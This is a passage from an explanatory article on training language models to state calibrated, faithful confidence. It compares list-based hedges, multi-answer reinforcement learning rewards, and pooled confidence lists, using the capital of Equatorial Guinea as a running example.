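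Both methods improve faithfulness. In the Malabo answer, they could bring the stated 99% closer to the share of attempts that produce Malabo, but they would not change whether Ciudad de la Paz appears. A model trained by the first method would name that city only on the rare attempts when it was the answer, and would then call it impossible.

### Why one number may be easier to learn than a list

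These successes are consistent with the failure with lists, because stating a confidence in Malabo requires only one fact about the answer distribution, the share of its most common answer. A list also requires the other answers and a weight for each.

A model could also learn to state the right number from clues that apply to many questions. Answers about famous people and large countries tend to be more consistent than answers about obscure film directors, and a model that learned this pattern on PopQA could apply it to new questions. It couldn't use such a pattern to determine whether its second answer for Equatorial Guinea is Bata or Ciudad de la Paz, because that depends on what it has learned about that country. This difference would explain why training on lists helped only on the memorized questions, but none of the studies tested that explanation.

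The experiments also used different models and amounts of training data. Eikema and colleagues had about 56,500 hedged answers to train on, and Kirchhof and colleagues had 10,000 summaries. The metrics differed too, since SelfReflect penalizes missing details that don't affect cMFG. A fairer comparison would train one model on both tasks with the same questions. Rewarding lists directly for matching the model's samples is also worth trying, since Liu and colleagues succeeded with rewards where imitation had been less effective. Kirchhof and colleagues note that a reduced version of SelfReflect is fast enough to serve as a reward, but they didn't try it.

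Another approach is to change the answers instead of the hedge. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) trains models to sample from a distribution they can already state correctly, for uses such as simulating survey respondents. During training, the model answers the same prompt many times, and an answer earns more credit if the model has been giving it too rarely and less if too often. On new distributions, this substantially reduced the mismatch between the model's answers and the distribution, while largely preserving its other abilities. If the same training worked on factual questions, ChatGPT's hedge would become faithful because ChatGPT would answer Ciudad de la Paz in 1 of every 100 chats. Varying the answer this way is useful in a simulated survey but makes little sense for a question with one right answer.

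### Lists rewarded for being right

In multi-answer reinforcement learning, which Puri and colleagues introduced in March 2026, a model writes several different answers in one reply, each with a confidence. The reward for a set of *K* answers is

*R* = Σ correctᵢ − (1/*K*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − correctᵢ)²,

where correctᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q*ᵢ is the stated confidence in it. The first part rewards the model for including correct answers, and the second penalizes confidence that doesn't fit the facts. A set with duplicates earns nothing. When only one answer can be right, a set whose confidences add up to more than 1 loses a separate reward for following the required format.

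The formula doesn't include how often the model would give each answer, so it rewards the list for matching the truth, not for matching the model's own distribution. Suppose the model lists Malabo at 95%, Ciudad de la Paz at 4% and Bata at 1%. If Malabo is right, the reward is 1 − (0.0025 + 0.0016 + 0.0001)/3, or about 0.999. The reward would be the same whether the model's separate answers were always Malabo or were split evenly among the three cities.

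Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to give three answers to each prompt in three kinds of task. In the medical task, it suggested diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, and several could be correct. In the trivia task, it answered HotpotQA questions after the researchers had removed some or all of the relevant background text. In the third task, it wrote short programs. The researchers compared each set of three answers with three separate answers from a model they had trained to give one answer and a confidence. Coverage measures how many correct answers the three contain.

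| Task | Coverage, separate answers | Coverage, one set | Tokens, separate answers | Tokens, one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1,378 | 510 |
| Trivia | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1,782 | 622 |
| Programs | 0.89 | 1.38 | 518 | 251 |

The sets contained more correct answers and took less than half as many tokens to generate, because the model reasoned once instead of three times. In the medical task, though, the first answer in the set was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained to give one answer.

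The effect on calibration was mixed. In the medical task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the first answer was 0.01 with training on sets and 0.02 with training on single answers. For programs the gap fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but for trivia it rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1 even though fewer than 30% of its trivia sets contained the right answer.

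In a related comparison without stated confidences, 30 medical answers from the set-trained model contained about eight different diagnoses on average, compared with about four in 30 answers from the single-answer model. Many of the extra diagnoses, which the single-answer model seldom or never produced, were correct. Adding answers that a model asked for one answer would not give can therefore improve coverage.

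On the Malabo question, a model trained this way would always list exactly three cities, even if it had no real doubt. The confidence it gives each city should match the chance that the city is the capital. If there were a 5% chance that the capital had changed because of the planned move, the best reply would give Ciudad de la Paz 5%, even if the model always answered Malabo when asked for one city.

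Wang and colleagues used a format that suits the Malabo question better, because the model can list as many answers as it likes and leave some probability for "None of the above". They showed that prompting for such a list improves calibration, and they also trained models to write one. The reward depends on whether the top answer is right and how well its stated confidence matches that result, with a penalty if the list's probabilities don't add up to 1. On open-ended questions, Qwen3 4B's calibration error fell from 0.331 with prompting alone to 0.093 after training. The same model trained to state confidence in only one answer had an error of 0.254. Since the reward scores only the top answer, the other answers affect it only by taking probability away from the top one. The training doesn't require them to be answers the model would actually give.

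Wang and colleagues also sampled up to 16 of these lists for each multiple-choice question, added up the confidence that each answer received, and rescaled the totals to add up to 1. More samples generally improved calibration, and the best alternative needed almost six times as much computation to reach the same score. Pooling lists differs from counting answers, because Ciudad de la Paz could end up with 3% in the pooled list without coming first in any of the 16.
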